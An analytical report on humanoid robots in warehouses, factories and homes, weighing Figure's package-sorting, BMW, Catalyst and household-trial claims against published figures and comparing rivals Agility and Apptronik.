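| 60 hours, larger network | 4.05 | above 92% | at least 818 | up to 71 |

Training on six times as much data made the robot 59% faster and cut the share of wrongly turned labels by more than half. Figure concluded that the network still had too little data, because performance kept improving as the company added more. This is compatible with the February finding that quality matters much more than quantity, because that experiment compared carefully chosen recordings with a larger, messier set. In June, Figure increased the amount of data and described the whole set as high quality, so more data evidently still helps when the recordings are good.

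The larger network is a less clear improvement. It had 50% more parameters in the part that generates movements and saved about a quarter of a second per package. At 92% label success, it would turn about 30 more packages an hour the right way and about 24 more the wrong way. Whether that is better overall depends on how the site handles wrongly turned packages.

The summary at the top of Figure's post makes the result look slightly better than the detailed results do. It gives a speed of 4.05 seconds and label success of about 95%, compared with about 5.0 seconds and 70% in February. The detailed results give 94.4% for the network that took 4.31 seconds and only "above 92%" for the one that took 4.05, so the summary seems to combine the speed of one network with the accuracy of the other.

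Figure also tested what each new kind of sensing contributed by adding one at a time and training every version on the same 60 hours of data. The simplest version, which had no depth perception, placed its grasps badly. It also often stood idle for long periods because its input didn't show how long it had been in the same position. Adding stereo vision, which compares the images from two cameras to judge distance, made the grasps cleaner, but the long pauses continued. In the February tests, stereo vision had raised throughput by 60%, and the robot could also handle flat envelopes, which were not in its training data.

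Longer action chunks would have shortened the pauses but made the robot slower to react to surprises, so Figure instead gave the network a visual memory that combines information from recent video frames. The policy could then take into account that it had already flipped a bag, or that the label had been visible a moment earlier, and it stopped repeatedly flipping the same package. That saved another half-second per package.

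The last additions were force sensing and state history, a record of the recent positions of the hands, torso and head. State history lets the policy produce new chunks more often while keeping the movement continuous, so it can correct a bad grasp halfway through. Force sensing detects when the hand has touched a package or pressed it against the belt. With both, the robot stopped stalling, controlled its grip better, and reached 94% label success. Figure describes their combined effect, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The gain from any one addition might also have been different in another order.

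These comparisons are useful even though Figure ran them itself. If the company chose easy packages or a convenient belt, that would have helped every version of the network, so the differences between versions would still be informative. The absolute numbers are more doubtful. Figure measured the 94.4% success rate on packages it picked, and the rate could be much lower at a parcel hub with torn labels and overstuffed bags. Figure also doesn't say how many packages each percentage is based on. The margin of error would be well under one percentage point with 5,000 packages, but about two points either way with 500, which is nearly as large as the gap between the two 60-hour networks.

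### From 4.05 seconds to 2.9

The robots in the livestream took about 29% less time per package than the best version from June 2025, so they sorted about 40% more packages an hour. The software may not explain all of this gain, because the robot had changed too. The 2025 experiments used Figure 02, and the livestream used Figure 03, which Figure says has completely redesigned sensors and hands. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that the new cameras have twice the frame rate, a quarter of the delay and a 60% wider field of view. Figure had also replaced the original Helix with Helix 02, and the packages and the belt may have been different.

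More data alone could have cut the smaller network's handling time to 2.9 seconds. That would have taken about 280 hours of demonstrations if the time had kept falling at the average rate seen between 10 and 60 hours. This estimate extends the trend a long way and doesn't show what Figure did, but 280 hours is not a lot of recording for a company of its size.

Figure did not publish label accuracy for the livestream, which is the bigger gap in the comparison. The 2025 results show that a robot can become faster and less accurate at the same time. In May, Adcock described 90% success at flipping packages for the scanner as a goal, although Figure had reported about 95% label success eleven months earlier. The goal may have referred to a harder test or harder packages, but Figure may also have given up some accuracy for speed.

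Some improvement is still very likely. At the May pace, label success would have to fall to about 66% before the robot placed fewer packages correctly per hour than the larger 2025 network did. Viewers saw many errors, but nothing suggests that the robot got a third of the labels wrong. Errors would also matter to a warehouse, though, and at 90% label success the robot would make about 125 an hour, compared with at most 71 for the 2025 network.

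Some older weaknesses also seem to remain. In May, a viewer described missed grasps and dithering that resemble the problems Figure said it had solved in 2025. Such episodes may have become much rarer, but the size of any drop is unknown without counts from both years.

### Thirty rented homes

Neither the package experiments nor the May run shows how well a robot's skill carries over to a place it has not worked in before. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article by 腾讯科技, the technology desk of the Chinese company Tencent, explains that Figure's earlier systems, including the one that ran for 200 hours, learned from data collected where the robots were going to work. A customer's warehouse would have its own belts, lighting and parcels.

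Figure's best evidence on this comes from housework. On 17 September 2026 it announced Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02. Adcock (2026) wrote on X that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing tasks there "without any new training". He also posted four hours of footage. The robots tidied up toys, folded towels and made beds, in 140 trials of each chore. For comparison, Figure tested policies with the same design and the same training for each chore but no pretraining, the broad first stage of learning before a network is trained on a particular task. 박정환 (2026) reports the results in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers.

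| Chore | Without pretraining | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making beds | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text puts the first total at 9%, while its chart has 8%, which is the correct rounding.

The pretraining used Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. According to Fox, more than 90,000 people contribute each week, and together they add about 35 minutes of material every second, or roughly four hours per person per week. Figure had already tried a similar approach in *Project Go-Big*, which reported that robots could find their way through cluttered places after training only on video filmed from a person's point of view. No single chore used to test Helix 2.5, such as folding towels, made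 up more than 1.90% of the Index data.

Figure calls the result "zero-shot", although it had trained the robots on each chore in other places, using data specific to that task. The homes were new to the robots, as were the toys, towels and bedding. Figure also made a separate version of the network for each of the three chores. Each version ran in all 30 homes without adjustment.

Depending on the task, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or place two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet at the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat. There was no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. 爱范儿 (2026) reports in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* that the evaluation was blind. The strict scoring and blind evaluation make the comparison between the two sets of policies fairly convincing. Pretraining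 was the only thing Figure changed, and the difference between 8% and 56% is much too large to be chance.

The 56% total and the 94.4% for package labels measure different things. Helix 2.5 cleared all 14 toys about 40% of the time, which is what a robot that succeeded with 94% of individual toys would manage if each toy were an independent attempt. By the same reasoning, the 2025 package robot would have handled 14 packages in a row without a wrong label about 45% of the time. The calculation is rough because failures probably cluster in awkward rooms. Still, the robot's skill with a single object in an unfamiliar house may not have been far below its skill with a package at a familiar belt.

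It was much slower, however. In the footage, the robot needed more than five minutes for four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The time limits were also generous, at three minutes per towel and one minute per toy. The same article describes the robot missing the last item in a room and then trying again from a different angle, which is better than repeating the same failed grasp.

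极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) quotes two unimpressed competitors, and its reporter thought the homes looked like 30 well-lit show flats. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday had reported folding 778 of 785 pieces of clothing, or 99.1%. Sunday tested one garment per trial and Figure four towels, so the fairer comparison is with Figure's rate per towel, which would be about 89% if the towels were independent. Sunday is still well ahead, though its test may have been easier in other ways.

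Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoid systems, went further and said the numbers proved that imitation learning does not generalise at all. By his definition, a robot generalises only if it works in a new place every time. That is a strange standard for an experiment, though reasonable for a product. The pretrained policies did better than the others, so something clearly transferred from the recordings of people to the robots.

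It is less certain that more data will close the gap. Figure trained four networks on increasing amounts of Index data, up to eight times the smallest amount, and each doubling made them better at predicting the robot's next movement. The fourth result could be predicted almost exactly from the first three. But the experiment measured prediction errors, and a steady fall in these does not guarantee that the robot will finish steadily more chores. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

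The most relevant result for warehouses may be that Helix 2.5 needed only half as much task-specific data to match the success rate of a Helix 02 policy that had trained in the same place where Figure tested it. A household would probably not accept days of data collection before its robot could fold a towel, but a parcel hub might, since 60 hours of demonstrations is little time for a station that will do the same job for years. The hub could not accept a robot that fails at anything like the rate seen in the 30 homes, so reliability after on-site training matters more to this kind of customer than the ability to start work untrained.

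## Figure's customers, factory work and stated plans

Figure's longest known run for a customer was at BMW's Spartanburg plant in 2025, where its older Figure 02 robots loaded car parts for about 1,250 hours. The pilot lasted six times as long as the livestream and took place on BMW's production line. It should be better evidence than the livestreamed package sorting, but Figure published its totals and very little about how well the robots worked.

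### Sheet metal at BMW

Figure and BMW announced a commercial agreement in January 2024. BMW Group tested Figure 02 at Spartanburg before the long pilot. Board member Milan Nedeljković linked that trial to "determining possible applications for humanoid robots in production".

The pilot took place in the body shop. A worker there normally takes sheet-metal parts from a rack or bin and puts them on a fixture, a frame that holds them in place while six-axis robots weld them together. Figure 02 did this job instead, loading three parts in each cycle. It had about two seconds to place a part within five millimetres of the right position, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. BimmerLife's *Humanoid Robot Figure 02 Flexes Upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg* (2024) reported that the robot had to cut four minutes from its cycle to meet production standards.

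Figure set targets for speed, accuracy and interventions. The target for a full cycle was 84 seconds, including 37 seconds to load the parts after the fixture's door opened. In every shift, the robot had to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and nobody should have to pause or reset it. A ten-hour shift fits 428 such cycles, so the accuracy target allowed about four faulty ones. To meet the intervention target as well, the robot would have had to recover from those four without help.

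Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) pointed out that Figure did not say how close the robots came to any of these targets. Figure instead gave totals of more than 1,250 hours of operation, 90,000 parts and 30,000 BMW X3 cars. The part and car totals measure the same output, since three parts for each of 30,000 cars makes 90,000.

Figure describes an 11-month deployment with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which would come to about 2,400 hours, nearly twice the reported total. In the same account, Figure also mentions six months of daily operation, and 26 weeks of 50 hours come to 1,300. Most likely, the robots worked regular shifts for about six months and Figure spent most of the other five on testing. Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, gives the length as ten months, so the companies may not be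 counting from the same day.

Loading 30,000 sets of parts in 1,250 hours works out to an average of one set every 150 seconds, well over the 84-second target. The robot itself may not have been slow, since it could not load a fixture that the welding robots were still using, and a stoppage elsewhere on the line would have kept it waiting. The hours may also include time when it stood ready. The totals come to about 720 parts per ten-hour shift, compared with nearly 1,300 at the target pace. In November 2024, before the regular shifts began, Figure released a video of the robot making up to 1,000 placements a day, and Adcock said then that the number would only improve.

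The robots walked more here than in the livestream. Figure estimates that they took 1.2 million steps and covered 200 miles, or about 40 steps and 11 metres for each car. Unlike a fixed arm, a robot on wheels could presumably have covered the same distance on a factory floor.

Figure gives the most detail about hardware failures. It calls them "minimal" without giving a number, and identifies the forearm as the most common point of failure. The forearm has to fit the parts for three directions of wrist movement into a small space that gets hot. In Figure 02, a circuit board in the forearm passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors, through cables that flexed as the wrist moved. Figure removed the board and those cables from Figure 03, whose wrist motors communicate directly with the main computer. That change may partly explain why no hardware failed during the 200 hours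 in May. Pilots are useful for finding faults of this kind, which can take hundreds of hours to appear.

### The argument about the "fleet"

In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. But a BMW spokesperson, Steve Wilson, told Fortune (2025) that only one Figure robot worked in the plant at any given time, and that it was practising with parts outside production hours. In early March, Adcock told a conference that the robots were "running everyday now". According to BMW, the work moved into live production sometime that month, still with a single robot doing the same task.

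Wilson would not say whether BMW had one robot or several that took turns. Adcock then posted a video of a robot loading parts on the line, with the comment "This isn't a test". A second robot stood idle beside it. BMW referred questions about the discrepancies to Adcock, but neither he nor Figure's representatives answered them before Fortune published its article in April.

Figure's account of the pilot, released that November, mostly supports BMW's version. The whole project used two robots, according to Assembly Magazine. If the 11 months ended around the time of the announcement, they began near the turn of the year, and the six months of daily shifts began around May. The robots would therefore still have been in testing in February, when Adcock wrote of a fleet. He may have used "end-to-end operations" to mean only that a robot did its own task from start to finish, but few readers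 would have understood the phrase to mean one robot practising with three pieces of metal after hours.

BMW never denied that the partnership was real, and the robots later worked daily on the line. But Adcock made his claim several months before it was true, so the dispute is mainly a reason to be careful with his descriptions of work that outsiders cannot see.

### Sequencing with Figure 03

Figure 03 started work at Spartanburg in June 2026, in an assembly and logistics building called Hall 52. It sequences parts and loads them into a cart. Once the cart is full, an automated tugger train or a mobile robot takes it to the workers who fit the parts.

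In the body shop, the robot loaded the same three parts onto the same fixture all day. For sequencing, it has to find loose parts in large containers, where they may partly hide one another. It picks them up with both hands while stepping sideways to stay within reach. Some parts are thin-walled and need a light grip. Pulling the cart takes considerable force and could easily upset the robot's balance. Figure says Helix 02 controls all of this.

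Mistakes are also likely to have worse consequences. In the livestream, a package with its label the wrong way up could go round again. A part in the wrong slot of a sequencing cart reaches the line when the worker needs a different one, and unless someone notices and fetches the right part, the wrong one goes into a car. The variety of parts may also grow, because BMW plans to start building the electric iX5 in Hall 52 at the end of 2026, alongside versions of the X3.

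BMW and Figure describe the job differently. Torka calls it a "project" and says the use case "offers potential for further development and scalability". In Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, a BMW spokesperson said the company was concentrating on "validating the application and gathering operational experience" and gave no target for the number of robots. Figure ends its announcement by claiming that general-purpose robots can "master the cognitive and dexterous tasks that have bottlenecked manufacturing logistics for generations". But in its list of highlights it calls the work a "first demonstration", which is closer to BMW's description.

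BMW's wording is the better guide to what has happened so far. Robot development continues at the plant and at Figure, so the robot was probably not finished for this job when it arrived. BMW's safety experts are also helping to decide clearances and spacing around it. Neither company has published how many robots there are, how many hours they have worked, how many parts they move, how often they choose or place the wrong part, or how often a person steps in. Automotive Logistics reports that one robot can take over while another charges, as in the livestream, so the job presumably needs at least two robots.

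BMW has given Figure 03 a harder task, though only as a trial, and probably would not have done so if it had found Figure 02 useless. But BMW could also have kept humanoids on the sheet-metal line and added more of them. Instead, Figure retired Figure 02 and took the robots back, and neither company has announced a replacement there. If Figure 03 had taken over that job, it would have been easier to tell whether a humanoid is worth its cost after the novelty wears off.

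### Catalyst Brands and Brookfield

On 26 May 2026, five days after the livestream ended, Catalyst Brands (2026) announced a commercial partnership with Figure. Catalyst owns the department-store chain JCPenney and holds licences for clothing brands such as Aéropostale and Brooks Brothers. The companies can hardly have negotiated the agreement in five days, so the livestream probably did more to publicise the deal than to win the customer.

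The work is to start at Catalyst's distribution centre in Reno, Nevada, which had a $40 million upgrade in 2024. The centre uses Joey Pouch, a pouch sorter made by the automation company SDI. In this type of system, each item travels in its own pouch on an overhead track, and the sorter rearranges the pouches to group the items in each order. Chain Store Age's *JCPenney parent Catalyst Brands enters humanoid robot partnership* reports that the Reno system covers induction, sorting and packing, with a printer for invoices and shipping labels at each packing station.

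Catalyst says the robots will first help its workers with "sequencing" for this system, but doesn't say which movements that involves. If it means putting items into pouches, the job would be a form of induction, as in the livestream. Much of the stock is clothing, which tends to come in soft bags, and one viewer in May thought the robots handled soft packages best. But putting a floppy bag into a hanging pouch differs from pressing it flat on a belt, so Figure would probably need new training data from the site.

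According to the announcement, Catalyst and Figure have yet to "identify the optimal use cases" across Catalyst's operations. The agreement gives Catalyst "optionality" to match the number of robots to its growth and busy seasons, which seems to mean that it can order more robots but has no stated obligation to do so. Neither company gave a number of robots, a price, a duration or a start date.

Brookfield, a large investment firm, has what Catalyst Brands calls "significant positions" in both Catalyst and Figure. Figure presents this as an advantage and writes of a "unified vision" for industrial automation. But the shared investor makes the agreement weaker evidence of demand for Figure's robots than an order from a retailer without that connection would be. Brookfield gains if Figure looks successful, and could gain even if the robots never save Catalyst any money. This doesn't mean that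 Brookfield arranged the deal or that Catalyst would accept robots that get in the way. Catalyst's managers still have to ship orders from Reno and would have to deal with a failed installation.

It is unclear whether any robot has started regular work in Reno. On the day of the announcement, Figure wrote that "we are seamlessly integrating into Catalyst's distribution facility", and a photo caption in Chain Store Age said that robots were rolling out in the supply chain, but neither reported a robot working a shift. More than six months later, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) named Catalyst as a customer but gave no details of the work. Figure usually publicises its robots' achievements quickly, so the lack of hours or item counts from Reno suggests that the project is still at an early stage, though Catalyst may have asked for privacy.

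### The unnamed logistics customer and UPS

Figure said in early 2025 that it had a second customer, a major logistics company it did not name. According to notes on the podcast *Moonshots EP 156* (2025), Adcock said Figure had got its robots working for this customer in under 30 days, compared with a year for BMW, and believed it could now do the same in 48 hours. The package-sorting task shown in the livestream apparently dates from this period. Figure first showed a robot sorting parcels beside a conveyor in February 2025, in a video that hinted at a partnership with a logistics firm.

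That April, Davalos (2025) reported in *UPS in talks with startup Figure AI to deploy humanoid robots* that the parcel carrier UPS had been discussing a partnership with Figure since the previous year. The sources, unnamed people familiar with the talks, did not make clear what the robots would do. UPS said that it would not discuss "specific or potential vendor partners", and Figure declined to comment. UPS would fit the description of Figure's unnamed customer as a major logistics company, but nobody has confirmed that they are the same, and neither company has announced a deal.

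UPS is meanwhile spending $120 million on 400 truck-unloading robots from Pickle Robot, a Massachusetts company, according to Bloomberg's *UPS Buys Hundreds of Robots to Unload Trucks in Automation Push* (2025). It also uses fixed robotic arms in some of its buildings and has worked with Dexterity, another maker of industrial robots. This doesn't rule out Figure, because unloading a truck and feeding a sorter are separate jobs. But UPS, which had $9 billion to spend on automation, placed a large order for a single-purpose machine while its reported talks with a humanoid maker had led to nothing public.

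UPS is paying an average of $300,000 per Pickle robot in the order, perhaps including installation and support. A parcel carrier that will pay that much for a machine that does its job may well be waiting for humanoids to become reliable, and is probably not waiting for lower prices.

### A thousand robots, mostly at home

Figure builds its robots at BotQ, its factory in San Jose. It makes most components itself, including motors, actuators and batteries, because few suppliers make parts for humanoids yet. The company and Adcock have given several production rates in 2026. The table puts these rates in the same terms for comparison, assuming that a factory runs day and night all year, which BotQ may not do.

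| Reported by | Rate or capacity | Robots a year | Time per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBPN Digest, February | actual rate | 2,920 | 3 hours |
| TBPN Digest, February | goal "within months" | 17,520 | 30 minutes |
| Automotive Logistics | stated capacity | 12,000 | 44 minutes |
| Modern Robotics & A.I., December | capacity at full rate | 40,000 | 13 minutes |

The February numbers come from TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026), a summary of an interview. Only the first row describes robots that Figure was building. Figure also told Automotive Logistics that it was confident it could raise production to 100,000 within four years. In Sourcery's interview, *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*, Adcock discussed going from thousands of robots in 2026 to a million a year.

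Output seems to have been much lower than these capacities. Adcock announced the 1,000th Figure 03 at a company meeting in early November, without saying when Figure had finished it. In a podcast published on 16 November, he said there were "well over a thousand" robots on Figure's campus. At one robot every three hours around the clock, the factory would have built about 2,200 between the February interview and that podcast. At one every 30 minutes, it would have built 1,000 in three weeks, or in about three months with a single eight-hour shift on weekdays. Figure may have reached the faster rate for a while, but it is unlikely to have sustained it for long unless it sent many robots off campus. In November, Figure could still meet its goal of thousands of robots in 2026, but it had not clearly done so.

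Nearly all the Figure 03 robots whose locations are public seem to be with Figure. The company has more robots than people on its campus, where 700 to 800 staff work. The known work elsewhere would not need many robots. BMW has an undisclosed number that is probably small, Reno may have some, and the housework trials used 30 rented homes.

Figure has sensible uses for a thousand robots. Engineers can test new software on many machines at once, operators can record training data, and running the robots for long hours will expose weak parts. Figure also planned to have its own robots build the next generation at BotQ in 2026. That would be a real factory job, but Figure would be supplying, using and evaluating the robots itself, and it has not published results from the production line.

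These uses are still hard to reconcile with what Adcock said about demand in March 2025. According to *Moonshots EP 156*, he claimed that Figure could immediately sell 100,000 robots if it had them, and that 50 more of America's hundred largest companies were ready to sign. By December 2026 Figure had a thousand robots on its own campus and two named customers. Some customers may prefer secrecy, and others may be waiting for Figure 04, but a shortage of robots no longer explains why so few work for paying customers. More likely, each new job still needs data, engineering and safety work at the site, and the robots are not yet reliable enough to make that effort worthwhile for most buyers.

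### Price and rent

Neither BMW nor Catalyst has disclosed what it pays. The only published prices are Adcock's March 2025 targets of $20,000 to $30,000 per robot at large volumes, or a lease of $300 a month. The lease works out to $10 a day, or about 40 cents an hour, according to the podcast notes.

The hourly figure is for a robot that works every hour of the month. On BMW's schedule of 50 hours a week, the same lease would cost about $1.40 an hour. A station like the one in the livestream, with one robot working and two on chargers, would cost about $1.25 an hour if it never stopped. These rates are all far below an American warehouse wage, so the rent would matter much less to a customer than the robot's speed, its errors, and the wages of whoever looks after it.

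Figure probably could not make money at this rent. At $300 a month, a lease would take five and a half years to bring in $20,000 and more than eight to bring in $30,000, before subtracting the cost of repairs, software or support. Figure retired its second model about 15 months after introducing it. To recover a robot's price at that rent, the company would have to keep it in service several times as long or charge separately for software and maintenance. The $300 rent is best read as an illustration of how cheap Adcock hopes robot labour will become.

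In March 2025, Adcock said the new design would make Figure 03 90% cheaper than Figure 02. In November 2026, Koetsier reported the same reduction after 1,000 robots, so by the company's own account, it met this target. But without knowing the cost of Figure 02, we can't tell from the percentage how close Figure 03 has come to $20,000.

### Figure 04 and the home

Adcock has called Figure 04 the "iPhone one moment" for humanoid robots since at least February 2026. The design was complete by November, including a new hand that can track its fingertips to the millimetre, but he has not said when the company will unveil the robot. Customers considering Figure 03 have to decide whether to wait. It would also be wasteful for Figure to build Figure 03 at full rate just before replacing it, which may partly explain the gap between BotQ's capacity and its output.

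Figure also plans to spend heavily on its software. In February, Adcock expected to spend at least $100 million on training data in 2026, and he called data the main obstacle to general-purpose robots. In September, Figure agreed to buy an initial $3.5 billion of computing from Nscale, a British cloud company, with the first of the new chips due in the second half of 2027. Adcock said the company was "largely constrained by data and compute" in bringing robots to homes. The initial commitment is larger than the cash he reported in November, which was just over $2 billion, so Figure will need to raise or earn a good deal more.

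Figure originally planned to put businesses first, but it has since moved the home up in its plans. In early 2025, Adcock brought home testing forward by two years, to 2025, because of Helix, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI accelerates timeline for household robot launch*. The first tests were to take place in engineers' homes, and he called the home "the Wild West" because it is so much harder than a workplace. The first substantial results came from the 30 rented homes in September 2026, when the robots failed 44% of the time. Testing in a few homes in 2025 would have met Adcock's stated target, but the 2026 results suggest that the earlier tests did not produce a usable product two years sooner.

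Safety is also a greater concern in homes than in a factory where the employer can keep people away from the robots. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., he alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives that its robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and will discredit his allegations in court. No trial has tested either side's account. Figure 03 has soft outer parts meant to make it safer, but the company has not published test results showing how hard the robot can hit someone.

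Adcock's latest target, which he gave in the November podcast, is for a Figure robot to do several hours of chores in any home "in the next sub six months, perhaps even sooner". That means by about May 2027, though he said he couldn't promise it. A robot that fails at two chores in five would have to improve enormously by then, since a few hours of housework involve many chores. At the success rate in the 30 homes, it would complete five in a row about 6% of the time. Even if Figure meets the target, Adcock says consumer sales will have to wait until the company has proved the robot is safe and reliable, and households would probably lease it.

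## What rival humanoids are doing in warehouses and factories

Agility Robotics probably has fewer robots than Figure, but more of them are with customers, and one customer has rented its Digit robot for more than two years. Agility also had to disclose much about its business before its shares began trading in November 2026, so outsiders can check some of its claims against its accounts.

### Digit at GXO

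GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, began testing Digit in Flowery Branch, Georgia, in late 2023 and has rented it since June 2024. The robot carries totes to conveyors alongside the site's other automation. It can lift up to 35 pounds (16 kilograms) and work up to 20 hours a day, according to GeekWire. Sacra's *Agility Robotics* lists a four-hour runtime among the planned improvements, so the current model presumably runs for less than four hours on a charge.

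By October 2026 Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at the site, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) notes that neither company has said how many hours this took. Agility's investor slides list three robots at GXO.

A rough calculation suggests the robots have not been very busy. There were about 600 weekdays between the June 2024 agreement and the October 2026 announcement, so 100,000 totes comes to about 170 per weekday, or fewer than 60 for each of three robots. At a slow pace of one tote a minute, a robot would finish its share in an hour. The real total may be well above 100,000, and GXO may have started with a single robot. But even if the total were 300,000, three robots working at that pace would have been idle for most of an eight-hour shift.

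Agility reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task". If that means two totes in a hundred went wrong, the robots made about 2,000 mistakes in the first 100,000 totes, and a person may have had to deal with many of them. "While on-task" presumably excludes time when a robot was stopped. Neither company has published how often a person steps in.

GXO plans to use Digit at two more sites, in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee, from early 2027. The robots will help with online orders and routine handling. GXO will start with the current Digit 4 and move to Digit 5 once Agility starts selling it. The companies have not disclosed how many robots GXO will use, what it will pay, or how much it expects to save.

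GXO knows Digit better than any other customer, so its repeat order is stronger evidence for the robot than a video. But the order doesn't show that Digit saves money yet. Patrick Kelleher, GXO's chief executive, has said that the company has not made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years, according to Nexithon Technologies. GXO seems to be paying to learn how to use the robots before they become profitable.

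### Toyota, Schaeffler and Mercado Libre

Digit's other customers have released less information. After a pilot, Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm signed an agreement in February 2026 to rent seven robots, and it was putting three of them to work in April. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* lists a plan for seven to ten robots at the plant in Cambridge, Ontario, and describes their range of tasks as narrow. Agility Robotics says only that the companies will look at very repetitive and physically taxing jobs on the production line. Agility has not published any output figures from the plant.

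Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and other industrial parts, uses Digit in its American plants. It said in December 2025, and again in July 2026, that it had three of them, but Agility's slides list eight. The larger number may include robots ordered but not yet in use, though neither company has explained the difference. When the partnership began in 2024, Schaeffler saw potential for "a significant number of humanoids" across its 100 plants by 2030. Schaeffler is also an investor in Agility, so its business is weaker evidence than GXO's. The agreement between Figure and Catalyst is weaker evidence for the same reason, since Brookfield has a stake in both.

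Mercado Libre, the Latin American online retailer, agreed in December 2025 to use Digit to handle goods for customers' orders at its warehouse in San Antonio, Texas, and may later use the robot in Latin America. The number of robots, their hours and their output are unpublished. Amazon said in 2023 that it would begin testing Digit, and Agility now lists Amazon among the companies deploying it. The farm-machinery maker AGCO is also exploring Digit, according to *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More* (Koetsier, 2026).

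Some of Agility's nine customer sites probably did not have a robot yet. Crowe reported that Agility had deployed Digit at all nine, but Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* refers to "deployment commitments" at nine facilities, and 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026) describes them as places where Digit is in use or soon will be. Agility wants to have up to 25 sites by the end of 2027.

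### How much of Digit's work is paid

Agility says its Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in real-world settings, counting both customer programmes and commercial work at all sites. That is far more than any other American humanoid maker has reported from customers' sites. A single robot would need about nine years to reach that total if it ran 20 hours a day, every day, or about 31 years if it worked one shift each weekday.

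Agility's filings suggest that customers paid full rent for only a small part of its robots' work. Agility charges $8,500 a month to rent a Digit 5, including software and maintenance, plus about $25,000 for installation. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's reading of the filing, found that all the rental income for 2025 was part of a $213,349 revenue line that also included fees for training, software support and development programmes. That total would cover the rent on two robots for a year at $8,500 a month. In the first half of 2026, Agility sold no robots and took in $174,362 altogether, enough to cover the rent on about three for those six months.

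Agility evidently has more robots than that at customers' sites. At the end of 2025 it had $15.9 million of property and equipment, mostly deployed robots. That would be about 100 robots at $150,000 each, which is roughly what Agility expects the parts for a Digit to cost when it launches the new model. Sankar thinks Agility was spending considerably more per robot in 2025, so the fleet was probably several dozen. Agility must have been earning much less than $8,500 a month, or nothing, from most of these robots. Rents for Digit 4 may be lower, and pilots may be free, but hours of operation are clearly not the same as hours that a customer paid for.

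At this price, Sankar calculates, a Digit that runs one shift five days a week costs about $49 an hour, while an American warehouse worker costs an employer $24 to $28, including benefits or an agency's fee. The two cost about the same if the robot runs two shifts, or 330 hours a month, and gets as much done in an hour as a person. If it worked at half a person's pace, it would need to run 660 hours a month, or about 22 hours a day, which is more than the 20 hours a day that Digit can manage.

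Agility's rent of $8,500 a month is about 28 times the $300 a month that Adcock once suggested for a Figure robot. Agility's price is the more useful guide for a buyer planning next year's budget, since the company put it in a securities filing as part of a business plan.

Agility's largest order is for 1,000 Digit 5 robots, which one customer has agreed to rent for three years for more than $300 million. Digit 5 will lift 50 pounds (23 kilograms), have interchangeable hands and work near people without barriers. The customer is a related party, meaning it has some other tie to Agility, and the order depends on Agility reaching certain milestones and delivering certain features. According to 智东西, if the customer orders at least 1,000 robots, it also receives 453 warrants, or rights to buy Agility shares, for each one. The warrants, which it gains only as the robots go into service, give it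 a reason to order beyond the work the robots will do.

Agility had built about ten Digit 5 robots by November 2026. It plans to supply selected customers in the first half of 2027 and everyone else by the end of the year. The filing's illustrative plan shows around 800 deployed and operating in 2027. Agility's Oregon factory has enough space for this, since it could in principle make up to 10,000 robots a year. But the company would have to install most of the 800 before the general launch, and so far it has placed robots only a few at a time.

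### Apptronik's Apollo and the 2027 trials

On 12 November 2026, GXO signed a second large humanoid deal, for Apollo, the robot made by Apptronik in Texas. The deal covers up to 1,000 robots over four years, but Nexithon Technologies describes it as a letter of intent, and its conditions support that description.

GXO and Apptronik have worked together since 2024 and have tried Apollo on more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's test site, Robot Park. Apollo also completed a US pilot in 2026, but the results are unpublished. From 2027, GXO will test the robots in working warehouses. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) lists the jobs as picking, moving cases and totes, packing, and sorting. Some of the picking is "goods-to-person", in which a machine brings stock to a stationary picker, and some requires walking to the shelves.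 Comparing the two kinds of picking in the same trials could show whether Apollo's legs are worth having.

The companies will judge each job against joint targets for productivity, safety and operations. If Apollo meets them, the first regular deployment will follow in North America in late 2027, under a rental contract, and the companies "intend to progress" towards 1,000 robots. They have not published the targets, the sites or the rent. Nor have they published a minimum number of robots that GXO must rent if the trials succeed, so GXO could apparently end up renting none.

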